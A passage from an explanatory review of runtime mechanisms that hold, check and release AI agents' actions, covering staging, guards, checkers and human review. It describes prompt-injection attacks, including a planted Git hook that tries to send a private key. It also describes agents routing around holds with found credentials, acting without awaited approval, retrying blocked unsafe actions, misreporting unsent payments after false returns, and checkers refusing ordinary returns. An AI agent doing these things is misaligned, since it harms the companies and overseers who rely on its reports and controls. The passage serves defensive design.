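
Suppose the travel booking has number 7, and another agent, with number 5, is changing the same hotel reservation. The email waits because the hotel's frontier can't pass 5 until that agent finishes. After that, the frontier can rise to 7. If the other agent changed the reservation after the booking agent read it, Atomix detects the version change, aborts and retries. Work on unrelated reservations continues in the meantime.

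Holding an email back does not test whether it is right, so the operator has to supply a check that runs before each commit. Mohammadi and colleagues gave Atomix 22 transactions that broke a rule of the application. It committed all 22 without such a check and none with one.

The test of the hold on irreversible actions used a workflow that ended in an abort, so its message should never have been sent. The abort had one of five causes, with 100 trials for each: a failed tool, a plan that lost to an alternative, out-of-date information, a veto by the check, or a timeout.

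| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay (restore the agent and run it again) | 200 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong effect class | 300 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Compensation failed for every cause except the veto, because it acts only after the message has been sent. Checkpoint replay failed after tool failures and timeouts, when the restored agent sent the message again. In a matching test with valid sends, every method delivered all 500 messages, so Atomix did not reach zero unwanted sends by blocking everything.

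Two older techniques also scored zero. One splits each action into try, confirm and cancel steps, and the other combines locks with a log. Both hold the message until the transaction is ready, so the result is better evidence for holding messages in general than for Atomix in particular. Mohammadi and colleagues also claim that Atomix needs less code per tool, about 17 lines against roughly 50 and 30 for the other two.

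Atomix stood out less on task completion. On simulated customer-service work for a shop, the researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 30%, a rate they chose to stress the systems rather than to be realistic. Atomix finished 57% of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay finished 53%, a difference of one task and a statistical tie. Most of the other methods finished almost none. Checkpoint replay thus recovers about as well as Atomix, but it repeats actions that have already left the system.

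### Holding at the edge of the machine

Atomix tracks only what a tool's adapter reports. A coding agent can write and run a script that changes files or contacts servers without a separate tool call for each action. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole agent inside a small virtual machine and checks what crosses the machine's boundary. Tool calls and scripts look alike at that boundary because both end in file operations and network requests.

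Kairos releases whatever a written policy clearly allows and refuses what it clearly forbids. It holds the rest, in one of three ways:

- It applies a file change to a copy that only the agent can see.
- It holds a network request and gives the agent a stand-in reply, if the agent does not need the real one.
- If the agent needs the real reply, as when it fetches a web page, it has to wait for a decision.

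The purchasing agent can carry on while its payment is held if it only needs to know that the request has gone in, but not if it needs the bank's receipt number for the email.

A hold of this kind can produce evidence that did not exist when the agent made the request. Suppose a coding agent follows an online guide that tells it to install a hook, a script that Git runs at every commit. Many legitimate guides include this step, so the policy does not determine whether to allow it, and Kairos stages the file. The agent continues, and its next commit runs the hook, which tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The policy refuses that request. By default, Kairos uses a language model to judge held actions, and the model now discards the hook because of what it tried to do.

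On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as without protection (82.7%). When Hempel and colleagues set Kairos to refuse everything that the policy could not approve, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding uncertain actions for a decision therefore let the agent complete about twice as many ordinary tasks as refusing them. The mechanism adds about 2 ms to a file operation and 1 ms to a request, not counting the judge's time.

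Kairos does not hold the agent's replies to its user. It also does not hold traffic to the model's provider, because it treats that connection as internal. It can lose track of where data came from if the agent deliberately encodes it.

### Dry runs and previews

Amazon's cloud services and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, both offer a *dry run*, which tells a caller whether a request would succeed without carrying it out. Patil and colleagues cite both as examples and propose that more services extend the dry run to show the state that would result, so that a user can approve it.

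*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software whose tools can offer up to six operations, including a preview. If an agent asks for a repair ticket for a broken coffee machine at "downtown branch", the preview returns the branch the software identified, the confidence level of the match, and the employee who would get the job. The agent or a person can then confirm, and a separate operation creates the ticket. If the request needs a manager's approval, the software saves it with all its details and later carries out the saved version, so the agent cannot change it in between.

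The tool's developer has to build the preview. The service must resolve names, apply its rules and work out the change without saving anything. Of the 85 tools in Pan and Hou's system, 25 offer a preview, 38 only search, and 22 make changes without a preview. Even where a preview exists, their protocol lets an agent skip it.

On 50 tasks, agents succeeded in 88% with the redesigned tools and 64% with conventional ones. Most of the gain came from agents inventing fewer identifiers, because the new tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch". The gain is therefore weak evidence about the effect of previews. Average latency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 seconds, and the agent used 37% more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

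A preview forecasts an action, whereas staging holds back the action itself. An action can differ from its preview if something changes before it runs, or if it does something the preview leaves out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an application approves changing invoice 4711 from *pending* to *paid*. A trigger, which is a rule the database runs automatically, adds a notification whenever an invoice changes. The request doesn't mention the notification, and the database reports success.

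Their system, EffectMatch, makes the change inside a database transaction and keeps it open. It then compares the approved changes *A* with the changes *E* that the database has actually prepared:

- If *E* = *A*, it commits.
- If *E* ≠ *A*, it rolls everything back. Here *E* contains one change too many, so the invoice stays *pending* and the notification disappears.
- If it cannot establish all of *E*, it does not count the operation as a success.

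Before starting an operation, the software also looks for ways it could cause lasting changes. If the software finds one that it can neither watch nor block, it does not start the operation. On 206 public business tasks, it let every correct change through and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers introduced. However, somebody has to state the approved result in advance, and in one set of tests the researchers wrote those statements by hand. Stating the result in advance is feasible for an invoice's status but hard for an open-ended request.

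| | Preview | Staged request | Open database transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | The service's forecast | The request that will go out | The changes themselves, including those from triggers |
| What waits for release | Nothing | The request | The changes |
| What the tool must support | A mode that calculates without saving | Nothing, because the runtime keeps the request | Transactions that can stay open |
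| What can still surprise the checker | Anything that differs at execution | Whatever the receiver does with the request | Changes outside the watched tables |

The company can keep its own ledger entry in an open transaction, but it cannot do that with the other bank's records. It can only stage the payment request, or ask for a preview if its bank offers one.

### What commercial agents hold

Commercial agents mostly hold back one tool call at a time. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain, check each call before it runs. They use lists of permitted tools, format checks, and requests for a person's permission.

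A permission prompt holds the action until the person answers, but it shows only one request and not its results. In the outage example, the person would approve reading the logs and later approve the Slack message, without seeing that the logs had influenced the message. In another of Chen and colleagues' cases, a routine-looking setup command adds data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. The request does not show this, but the changed file appears in Cordon's shadow state.

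*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), a company's account of its own tool, describes a typical arrangement. In approval mode, a developer must confirm file edits and shell commands. The agent can read files without confirmation, because confirming every read would be too disruptive. The company also offers an autonomous mode for teams that have come to trust the agent.

Other coding agents ask the user to approve a plan. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), one part of the agent writes the plan without access to tools that could change files, and the user approves it or sends it back. After approval, the agent has all its tools, and the approval step does not prevent it from departing from the plan.

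Platforms that run long workflows mainly protect against crashes. Mohammadi and colleagues classify two of these platforms, LangGraph and Temporal, as able to save and resume a workflow but as having no general way to hold back the external actions of unmodified tools. A developer can add such a hold to a particular Temporal workflow.

### Actions that go around the hold

A hold can stop only the actions that pass through it. If the purchasing agent can find the bank password in a configuration file, it can write a script that pays directly, bypassing an outbox at the tool layer. Cordon blocks network access for commands by default and rejects or flags tools that cannot describe their effects, but it does not cover plug-ins whose effects it cannot observe. Atomix covers only calls that go through its adapters. Kairos places the hold at the edge of a virtual machine, which closes more of these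 routes, provided that the machine has no other route out.

*Agent Mesh* (2026) describes a platform whose agents work on a copy of the files, so a failed run leaves the originals unchanged. This worked, but the platform deliberately kept its event logs outside the workspace, where the cleanup did not reach. Thirty-five logs were still on disk, the oldest four days old.

*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) recommends releasing actions from one central point wherever an institution can force every effect through it. Where someone with separate credentials can still reach the target system, it recommends comparing the runtime's records with a complete journal that someone else controls. For the purchasing company, this could be the bank statement. The comparison can reveal a payment that bypassed the hold, but only after the money has left.

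### Wrong labels

The runtime also depends on what developers tell it about each tool. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors into Atomix's adapters and ran 200 trials of each kind:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Lists more resources than the tool touches | No harm, though unrelated work may have to wait |
| Lists too few resources | 66 conflicting changes |
| Puts an irreversible effect in the wrong class | 17 effects leaked |
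| Has no handler for cancelling the action | 35 effects leaked, with an alert |

The 17 leaks in this test and the 300 in the earlier one have the same cause, an adapter that doesn't signal Atomix to hold the message. The earlier test aborted every transaction on purpose, so its leak rate is much higher. Neither test measures how often developers mislabel tools. But when Sufi reviewed the draft reversibility classes of 148 tools, he changed nearly half, so such errors may be common. A cautious operator can have the runtime hold calls to any unclassified tool, though this means more waiting.

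### When only one of two actions succeeds

Suppose the check passes and the runtime releases the payment and the confirmation email. It has to send them one at a time. If the payment goes through but the mail server keeps rejecting the email, the transaction is half done, and the runtime cannot take the payment back.

In that case, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out and what failed. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no runtime can do better without help from the receiving services. With two-phase commit, each service would promise that it can do its part, and a coordinator would tell them to proceed only after all had promised. With try-confirm-cancel, each would make a reservation that the coordinator later confirms or cancels, like the hold on a payment card. Ordinary mail servers and most web services support neither protocol.

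The company can still choose the order. It should release the payment before the confirmation email, because it can resend a failed email, but if the email goes out first and the payment fails, the supplier has a false confirmation. Ordering helps less when both actions are hard to retract. If the company pays a supplier and then its payment to the shipping firm for the same order fails, a person has to decide whether to find another shipper or ask the supplier for the money back.

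## What can go wrong while an action is waiting?

A hold gives the company time to check a payment, but the agent may need a reply that the held action has not yet produced. The facts that the action was based on may also change before its release.

### Replying before there is an answer

An agent normally needs the result of one tool call before it takes the next step, but a held call has no result yet. The runtime can leave the agent waiting, or it can send a *placeholder acknowledgement*, a reply such as "queued" that the runtime writes itself. Atomix sends these for held emails.

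While a final confirmation email is held, the agent can continue with a placeholder result, because nothing it does afterwards depends on the recipient's answer. But when the purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier and offers 45,000 dollars for an order, its next message depends on whether the supplier accepts, refuses or names another price. Until the answer arrives, the agent can only work on something else. If a check holds each of its messages for half an hour, four messages add two hours to the negotiation.

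The wording of a placeholder can also mislead the agent. *RECEIPT* (2026), a paper on commands that don't behave as agents expect, uses the term *false return* for a call that reports success without performing the requested action. A placeholder that reads "OK" would be a false return, and the agent might then tell its manager that the supplier has been paid. A better placeholder states that the payment has not gone out and gives a reference number for checking later.

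Agents already need something similar for slow tools. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), who run agents at an X-ray research facility, mention a "submit-and-poll" arrangement in which the agent submits a job and asks for the result later. They advise that an agent's statement that it has finished must never replace the record of what was carried out. The purchasing company should likewise take its list of completed payments from the runtime's records, not the agent's summary.

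### Working ahead on a predicted reply

An agent could also guess the reply and carry on. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which spend much of their time waiting for compilers and tests. In 212 recorded runs of long programming tasks, the average run spent 9,315 seconds inside tools, and running calls in parallel saved only 54 seconds. Like AOSpec, TomasuLLM runs guessed calls in a private copy of the agent's computer. One model guesses the agent's next call, and another predicts what that call will return, so that the first can guess the following call without waiting.

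When the main agent asks for a guessed call, the runtime checks the result it already has. The files the call read must not have changed since it ran, the result must be intact, and the runtime must still be able to apply the call's changes. If any of these checks fails, the runtime runs the call normally.

The main agent receives only validated results of calls that ran, never predictions, and it receives them in the order it makes the calls, even if a later call finished first. In one run, the runtime checked a file's syntax early, but the agent then edited the file, so the runtime discarded the result and repeated the check. A wrong prediction does less damage because the predicted call still has a valid result, and the runtime discards only the guesses based on the prediction.

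This made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On 18 long tasks, the average speedup was 1.27 times, ranging from 1.03 to 2.07. Seven of these tasks hit a six-hour limit, so Yu and colleagues compared how long each version took to make the same progress on them. But the two guessing models used almost as much GPU time as the agent itself.

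The agents solved 41.7% of the bugs both with and without guessing. In an audit of 4,010 validation records, Yu and colleagues found no result that the runtime had wrongly accepted. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a test that relies on the clock, and the runtime caught or avoided all of them.

The method excludes most of the actions that a company would want to hold. The runtime blocks network sends from guessed calls and never works ahead on irreversible effects, service restarts or final submissions. It doesn't guess edits either, because their content depends on what the agent has read. The predictions matched 65% of the real results, and no chain of guesses had more than four calls accepted in a row.

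A runtime could in principle extend the idea to the held offer by predicting that the supplier will accept, preparing the order in a private copy, and keeping the work only if the supplier does accept. Any email or payment in the prepared work would also have to wait. Yu and colleagues did not test anything like this, and a supplier's answer is probably harder to predict than a compiler's output.

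### Approvals that go stale

If a system checks a fact and acts on it later, the fact can change in between. Programmers call this a *time-of-check-to-time-of-use* race. The gap may last milliseconds between two programs, but waiting for a person to approve an action can stretch it to days.

In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent 9 credits of its budget when request A goes to a person for approval. While A waits, request B goes through. Each request was within budget when the system checked it, but together they bring spending to 11 credits, over the limit. If the system checks the budget again when the approval arrives, it refuses A. It could also reserve credits for A at the start, so that B's check would count them.

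An agent may also be able to act without the approval it is supposed to wait for. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a reviewer who inspects and approves a proposed code change. Before agents, the reviewer usually held the login that authorised the change. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can go ahead without approval. The paper proposes storing each approval with the evidence behind it, and having the software that carries out the action compare this record with the pending action just before it acts.

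The runtime in *Right to History* (2026) reruns all its checks on an approved action, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the hold. It marks the action so that the rule that triggered the hold doesn't trigger another. If the operator has set a time limit and nobody answers within it, the runtime treats the request as rejected.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Checking again at release raises the question of which changes should stop an action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied this for 16 kinds of operation on computer infrastructure. In one, an agent wants to make a saved dataset the official one. The dataset has passed validation, and its record is at version 17. Before the agent's write, one of three things happens:

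- The dataset fails a new validation, and the record moves to version 18. The action is no longer safe.
- An audit counter in the record goes up, and the record also moves to version 18. The action is still safe.
- Somebody adds a note to the monitoring data, and the record stays at version 17. The action is still safe.

They compared three guards that check at the moment of the write. A *global guard* blocks the action if anything in the database has changed. A *version guard* blocks it if the record that the agent read has changed. A *predicate guard* ignores versions and tests whether the listed conditions for the action still hold, here that the dataset has passed validation and is not yet the official one. In the main test, a script made the change fall exactly into the gap between check and write, 3,520 times for each method:

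| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Predicate guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |

A separate check did not help here because the change always came after it. The guards added no noticeable delay. A stricter method, locking the record while the agent checks and writes, took 0.52 ms. The 80% depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so it does not predict how often a version guard would block safe actions elsewhere.

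In another test, up to 16 programs changed records at random moments while agents paused for a fraction of a second before writing. With 16 programs, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. A version guard would probably block even more actions held for several days, because there is more time for harmless changes. Atomix also uses versions to check for stale reads, so it has to repeat work after a harmless change.

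The predicate guard has the opposite weakness, because it checks only the conditions that its developers listed. Zheng, Long and colleagues tested five hazards that those conditions did not cover, 20 times each, and the predicate guard let every unsafe action through. The version guard stopped the three hazards that altered the record itself, including one in which the approval for giving somebody an access right expired before the write. It missed the two that altered other tables. In one of these, a program began to use a file that the agent was about to delete. Adding a condition about such uses did not make the deletion safe when the two operations overlapped. It became safe only when both operations had to take the same lock first.

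A version guard can also fail if it relies on the agent to supply the version number. When the guard took the number from the agent's request, it let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of decisions. Models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had read, and the check passed if the record had since reached that number. When the runtime kept the number instead, the guard let no unsafe writes through.

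An agent may try again after a guard blocks its action. In tests, agents retried an unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the record, but after only 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was. The tests used small open models, and the same team wrote both the guards and the rules for judging them, so the exact rates matter less than the large differences between methods.

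### An invoice amended after approval

Suppose the purchasing agent requests a payment of 20,000 dollars for another invoice on Monday. A manager approves it, and the runtime holds it until Wednesday, but something changes on Tuesday. The table compares a version guard on the invoice with a predicate guard, which requires that the amount and account number match the latest invoice and that the invoice is unpaid.

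| Change on Tuesday | Version guard | Predicate guard | Should the payment go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects its phone number | Blocks | Releases | Yes |
| The supplier lowers the price to 18,000 dollars | Blocks | Blocks | No, the company now owes less |
| The supplier gives a new bank account | Blocks | Blocks | Not until somebody has confirmed the account |
| The supplier postpones delivery by three months | Blocks | Releases | The manager should decide |
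| Another purchase uses up the month's budget | Releases | Releases | No |

Nobody listed the delivery date as a condition, so the predicate guard misses the postponement. The budget is not part of the invoice, so both guards miss the other purchase. The company could combine the two methods by releasing the payment after changes it has already classed as harmless and sending it back to the manager after any other change to the invoice. At release, the runtime would then have to check that:

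- the amount, account and invoice number in the request are the ones the manager approved;
- the invoice has not changed in any way that matters, and nobody has paid it in the meantime;
- the approval has not expired, and the manager and the agent still have the authority they had on Monday;
- the budget and the bank balance still cover the payment;
- the company still does business with the supplier.

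Because the transfer happens at the bank, a change can occur between the last check and the transfer, but the company can keep this gap very short. When changes came at random moments, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe if a check came just before a separate write, compared with as many as 66% without a check.

None of these checks would catch an account number that was already wrong on Monday.

### Shipping before the money is final

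A company can also act too early on somebody else's unfinished action. Suppose a shop has submitted a charge to a customer's card, but the charge could still fail. If the shop's agent sends the goods now and the charge fails, the shop loses the goods, but if the agent waits too long, the customer may cancel.

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) contains 321 simulated cases of this kind. The payment processor, the shop's ledger, its order system and its bank feed each hold information about the order. Their messages can arrive late, twice, in the wrong order or not at all, so their records often conflict. The agent gets the case 120 seconds into the simulation and has to ship by 600 seconds. It can read all four systems, wait, submit the charge again, ship, refund, write the order off, pass it to a person or close it.

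The agent can also query the true status of the charge, but the answer is "unknown" until the charge succeeds or fails. In one case, the charge succeeds at 300 seconds but the message to the processor's records gets lost. An agent that trusts those records may charge the customer twice, while one that keeps querying the true status learns of the success and ships in time.

Ninety of the cases form 45 pairs. At the moment of decision, the two cases in a pair look the same in all four systems and the true status of both is unknown, but one charge will succeed and the other will fail. An agent that acts at that moment can only gamble. Sharma scored each run by how much worse off the shop ended up than under a reference policy that knew in advance when and how the charge would resolve. Nine fixed policies, including the reference, each ran through every case five times, and three of them show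 the pattern:

| Policy | Correct | Correct in all five runs | Mean loss, all cases | Mean loss, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship as soon as the ledger shows the charge | 65.7% | 32.7% | $163.61 | $253.53 |
| Alternate between reading the systems and deciding | 54.0% | 17.4% | $128.19 | $116.97 |
| Do nothing irreversible until the true status is final | 85.4% | 85.4% | $31.37 | $103.91 |

The ledger records a charge when the shop submits it, well before anyone knows whether it will succeed. In 66.0% of runs, the policy that relied on this entry took an irreversible action before the charge had succeeded or failed. It still had the second-highest accuracy of the eight ordinary policies, because most charges succeed, but it had the largest loss on the pairs. It lost an average of $393.99 when the charge failed and $113.07 when it succeeded.

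When the outcome came only after the shipping deadline, the policy of waiting for the final status never made the best choice and lost $245.16 per case. Its good results elsewhere depend on a status query that is always right, which lets it ignore the contradictory systems. Sharma acknowledges that the benchmark therefore doesn't test how well an agent reasons about conflicting evidence.

Language models made the opposite mistake to the ledger policy. The three models Sharma could evaluate, all from Google, took an irreversible action too early in only 0.4% of runs, but on the pairs they tended to give up sales whose charges would have succeeded. They had been told that a submitted charge has no outcome until the processor produces one, which may have encouraged this caution. On 86 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash was correct as often as the waiting policy (93.0%) but lost about twice as much money,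 $13.99 against $6.30 per run.

Even a successful charge can be reversed later if the customer disputes it through the bank. Some of the simulated cases include such a dispute after a correct decision to ship. Sharma does not count the resulting loss against the agent, because no check it could have made at the time would have revealed the dispute.

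## What can judge a held action fit for release?

Rechecking a payment just before release can reveal that something has changed since Monday. If the account number was wrong from the start, the company needs a checker that can detect the error before the hold ends. The checker could be a fixed rule, a test of the result, a second language model or a person.

| Checker | What it can see | How long it takes | Errors it may share with the agent |
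|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, such as "the account must match earlier invoices" | The request, and the records that the rule names | Well under a second | None of the model's, but it misses whatever its author did not foresee |
| Test of the result, such as "the bank details match the invoice" | The state after the action, in a copy or an open transaction | Milliseconds to hours, depending on the test | A wrong expected result, if it comes from the same source |
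| Second model | The text that the runtime passes to it | Seconds | Misreadings, false documents and planted instructions |
| Person | The request, and anything the person looks up | Minutes, plus the queue | The agent's version of the facts, if the person relies on it |

The purchasing agent's wrong account number came from the invoice, so the test in the table would pass. The rule would catch the error because it uses older invoices, and a second model or a manager would also need those invoices to catch it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval design, makes the point that the information people need to judge an action may not be in the action.

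Shared errors also limit what a company gains from using several checkers. Suppose two checkers each catch 80% of wrong actions. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of wrong actions get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 20% do.

### Rules for a single task

Someone has to write the rules for judging held actions, and language models are not yet reliable at it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

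The plans in Shavit's audit are less ambitious. Each one lists the tools the agent should need, limits some of their arguments and may put steps in order. Ordinary code can then check a call in a median of 5.7 millionths of a second. Shavit replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and added the checks one at a time:

| Checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks with a flagged call |
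|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – |
| Tools in the plan | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

With all three checks, the audit flagged about 89% of malicious calls and 25% of ordinary ones. A reasoning model, GPT-5.2, then re-examined only the flagged calls. It received the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not the tool results, so instructions planted in a document could reach it only if the agent had copied them into a call. It cleared 23 of 73 flagged ordinary calls and one of 238 flagged malicious ones, taking a median of 3.6 seconds per call. The share of attacks that succeeded did not change, and the share of ordinary tasks with a flag fell from 40.8% to 34.2%. The model tended to keep flags because it could not verify where an argument came from without the tool results.

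These figures assume that an agent gives up when the audit blocks a call. In a study that Dantas and colleagues describe, agents found other unsafe routes, so blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. Shavit also ran a live test with GPT-5.2 as the agent, but it ignored the planted instructions in all 20 runs, so the audit had nothing to prevent.

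The audit targets attacks, and it would probably miss the purchasing agent's mistake. Shavit tells the planning model to leave an argument unrestricted if the agent has to look it up. The company asked the agent to pay the invoice, so the plan would include the payment tool and leave the account number unrestricted.

### Whether somebody could undo it

A checker can decide whether to release an action by whether it can be reversed, without judging whether it is right. In *POLAR*, a person records in advance which tool reverses which, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent attempts a call that would change something, the software searches these records for a sequence of calls that would undo the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the sequence its lowest step score. It blocks the call unless it finds a sequence that scores at least 0.80. Some compensations that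 lose a little, such as a cancellation with a fee, score 0.81 or 0.855 and pass.

The researchers tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with 150 runs for each combination of model and business. The average task score, also between 0 and 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. At the airline, the scores of four weaker models rose by 0.11 to 0.18 and the scores of two stronger ones fell. At the shop, the score of one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The calls that the software refused most often at the shop included returns and exchanges, which are ordinary customer requests.

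The search for a way to undo an action may not have caused the gains. In a separate test with one weak model at the airline, the researchers disabled the records that the software needed, so it refused nearly every change. The agent's score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 gain with the full records. Nobody labelled the 1,745 refused calls as right or wrong, so the number of errors among them is unknown.

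A company can use reversibility to decide which held actions need a closer look, but not to identify the wrong ones. A rule that released only reversible actions would release a ledger entry with the wrong amount, because somebody can correct it, but would hold a correct payment by instant transfer.

### Confirming the steps that change something

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which of an agent's steps decide whether it succeeds. It compared runs on simulated airline and retail tasks with a successful reference run, measured how much the numbers of state-changing steps and of other steps differed, and estimated how each difference affected the odds of success.

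One extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and the business. For other steps, the cut was 1% to 19%. A 96% cut would lower an agent's chance of success from 80% to about 14%. State-changing steps made up only 14–18% of all steps.

The result partly follows from the tasks themselves, because serving an airline customer mostly means making the right changes to a booking. Success on these tasks also doesn't measure what a read may have disclosed. Still, the result supports checking a small share of steps closely over checking all of them lightly.

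SABER does this with a second model. Before each state-changing call, the second model reminds the agent of the rules that apply, restates the call in plain language and asks the user to confirm. This interrupts about one turn in six. SABER also shortens the conversation the agent has to read. Success rates rose in ten of twelve comparisons on customer-service tasks, by 1.6 to 19.7 percentage points, and fell slightly in two. Cuadron and colleagues tested the parts separately with the model Qwen3-Thinking, on tasks whose errors they had corrected:

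| Safeguard | Airline tasks | Shop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 66.9% |
| Reminder | 68.0% | 80.8% |
| Confirmation | 68.7% | 80.5% |
| Both | 78.7% | 77.7% |

On the airline tasks, Qwen3-Thinking gained about 10 points when it served as its own second model, and nearly 20 with a different Qwen3 model in that role. A model that checks itself may repeat its own mistakes, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

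The "user" who confirmed the calls was another language model, given instructions about what it wanted as a customer. It answered every request and never tired. It also had an easier judgment to make than the purchasing company's manager would, since a customer knows which flight she wants, but the manager doesn't know the supplier's account number from memory.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 actions, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. On average, it flags 8 wrong actions, misses 2, and flags 49.5 right ones. About 14% of the flagged actions are therefore wrong.

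In general, if a share *p* of actions is wrong, and the checker flags a share *d* of the wrong actions and a share *f* of the right ones, then

share of flags that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the same checker, the result depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong:

| Wrong actions in 1,000 | Stopped | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
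| 10 | 8 | 2 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 1.6% |

As agents improve, a larger share of the checker's flags will be false, and a reviewer who sees only flagged actions will find that almost all of them were flagged by mistake.

The checker is still useful. In the middle row, it reduces the error rate from 1% among all actions to about 0.2% among those it lets through. If a person spends three minutes on each flag, reviewing the 57.5 flags takes just under three hours, or about 22 minutes for each error stopped. That time is well spent on payments of 50,000 dollars but not on meeting reminders.

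Shavit's audit detects more but raises far more alarms. Nobody has shown that its rates for attacks also hold for ordinary mistakes. If they did, it would stop about 9 of the 10 wrong actions and flag about 248 right ones, so 3.5% of its flags would be correct. The reasoning model would clear nearly a third of the false alarms and raise that share to about 5%.

### How many reviewers a hold needs

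If the company holds 60 actions an hour and each takes three minutes to review, the reviews take 180 minutes of work every hour. Three reviewers could keep up only if they never paused and the actions arrived at even intervals; otherwise, the queue would keep growing.

A fourth reviewer makes the queue manageable. In a standard queueing model, where actions arrive at random and review times vary around their average, the mean wait before a review begins is

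*W* = *C* / (*cμ* − *λ*)

where *c* is the number of reviewers, *μ* the number of reviews each can do in an hour, *λ* the number of actions arriving in an hour, and *C* the probability that all reviewers are busy. For four reviewers at 20 reviews an hour each:

| Actions per hour | Time reviewers are busy | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75% | 1.5 minutes |
| 72 | 90% | 6 minutes |
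| 76 | 95% | 13 minutes |
| 80 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Between the first and third rows, the number of actions rises by about a quarter, but the wait becomes nearly nine times as long. An agent that gets faster can therefore suddenly overwhelm its reviewers.

Screening actions with a checker first would leave the reviewers with less to do. The one that flags 57.5 actions in 1,000 would send them about 3.5 of the 60 actions an hour, roughly ten minutes of work for one person. The company would then depend on the checker alone for every action it does not flag. Without a checker, the company has to accept longer holds, hire more reviewers or let each review get shorter.

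### What people do with many requests

Evidence from software development suggests that reviews become less thorough as AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and their 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for review before they join the shared code. The data ran from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

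| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent human approval | About 50% | About 50% |

The median reviewer went on commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved in silence roughly doubled.

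A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read the code and found nothing to say. The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss incidents and maintenance problems. Reverts also count only errors that somebody noticed. And because the company can revert a code change, its reviewers may reasonably have been less careful than they would be with a bank transfer.

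People also tire of approving an agent's individual actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust, so it is a poor reason to give an agent wider permissions.

Some people switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not show what the action would do. The reports cover only damage, so they do not show how many mistakes the prompts prevented.

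### The case for human approval and the case against

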